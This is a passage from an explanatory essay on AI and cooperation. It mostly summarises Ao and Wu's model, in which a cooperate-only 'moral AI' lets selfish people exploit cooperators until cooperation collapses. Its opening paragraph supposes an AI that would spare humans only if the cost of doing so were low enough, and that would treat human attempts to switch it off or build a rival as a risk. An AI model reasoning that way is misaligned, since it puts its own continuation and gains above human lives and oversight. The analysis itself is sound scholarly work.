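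That is a low threshold, but an AI that didn't care about humans at all would still not meet it. The AI might also have to give up much more to spare humans at first, while it still depends on land and power stations on Earth. If it had to give up 600 during that period, it would spare them only if it gave their losses more than 0.6 of the weight of its own. Humans might also build a rival AI or try to switch the first one off, which would make leaving them alone riskier. The reply is therefore most convincing about a distant future, and humans would have to survive the earlier period to reach it.

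### When moral AI rewards selfish people

Even an AI that always cooperates might not make the world more cooperative in the long run. Ao and Wu model a population in which people use AIs to deal with strangers. Each person meets a random stranger once and can either cooperate or take advantage. Some people are selfish, and the others are conditional cooperators, who want to cooperate if they think the stranger will too. Each person chooses between two free AIs, a "moral AI" that can only cooperate and an unconstrained one that leaves the choice to its user. People can see which AI a stranger has chosen, but not the stranger's preferences.

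In Ao and Wu's example, two people get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if neither does. If only one cooperates, that person gets nothing and the other gets 5. Without AI, cooperation is possible only if at least half the population are conditional cooperators. If only 40% are, nobody cooperates and everyone gets 1.

Moral AI lets some of that 40% show that they will cooperate. By Ao and Wu's formula, 70% of the conditional cooperators adopt it. Conditional cooperators then get about 1.3 on average, more than before. But selfish people get about 2.1, because they can take advantage of anyone whose AI has to cooperate.

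Ao and Wu assume that preferences become more common when they bring higher material payoffs. Moral AI at first makes people behave better, but under this assumption the share of conditional cooperators then falls from 40% towards about 17%, at which point nobody uses moral AI and all cooperation stops. Without moral AI the share would have stayed at 40%, though those people would have had no chance to act on their preferences.

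In this model, human preferences evolve while the AI's rules stay fixed, so it can't show what values an AI would develop. It also leaves out repeated interactions, which have often protected cooperators. Its result is a warning about a world where people mostly deal with strangers they will never meet again, and where selfishness spreads because selfish people do better.

The result can change if people are free to refuse a deal. In one possible outcome, everyone, including the selfish, uses moral AI and refuses to deal with anyone who doesn't. Everyone then gets a payoff of 3, so selfish preferences have no advantage. This isn't guaranteed, because selfish people still do better in some other outcomes of the model. The right to refuse also matters only if walking away is better than being exploited. Someone who would starve without the deal has to accept it whatever AI the other side uses,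 and the original result returns.
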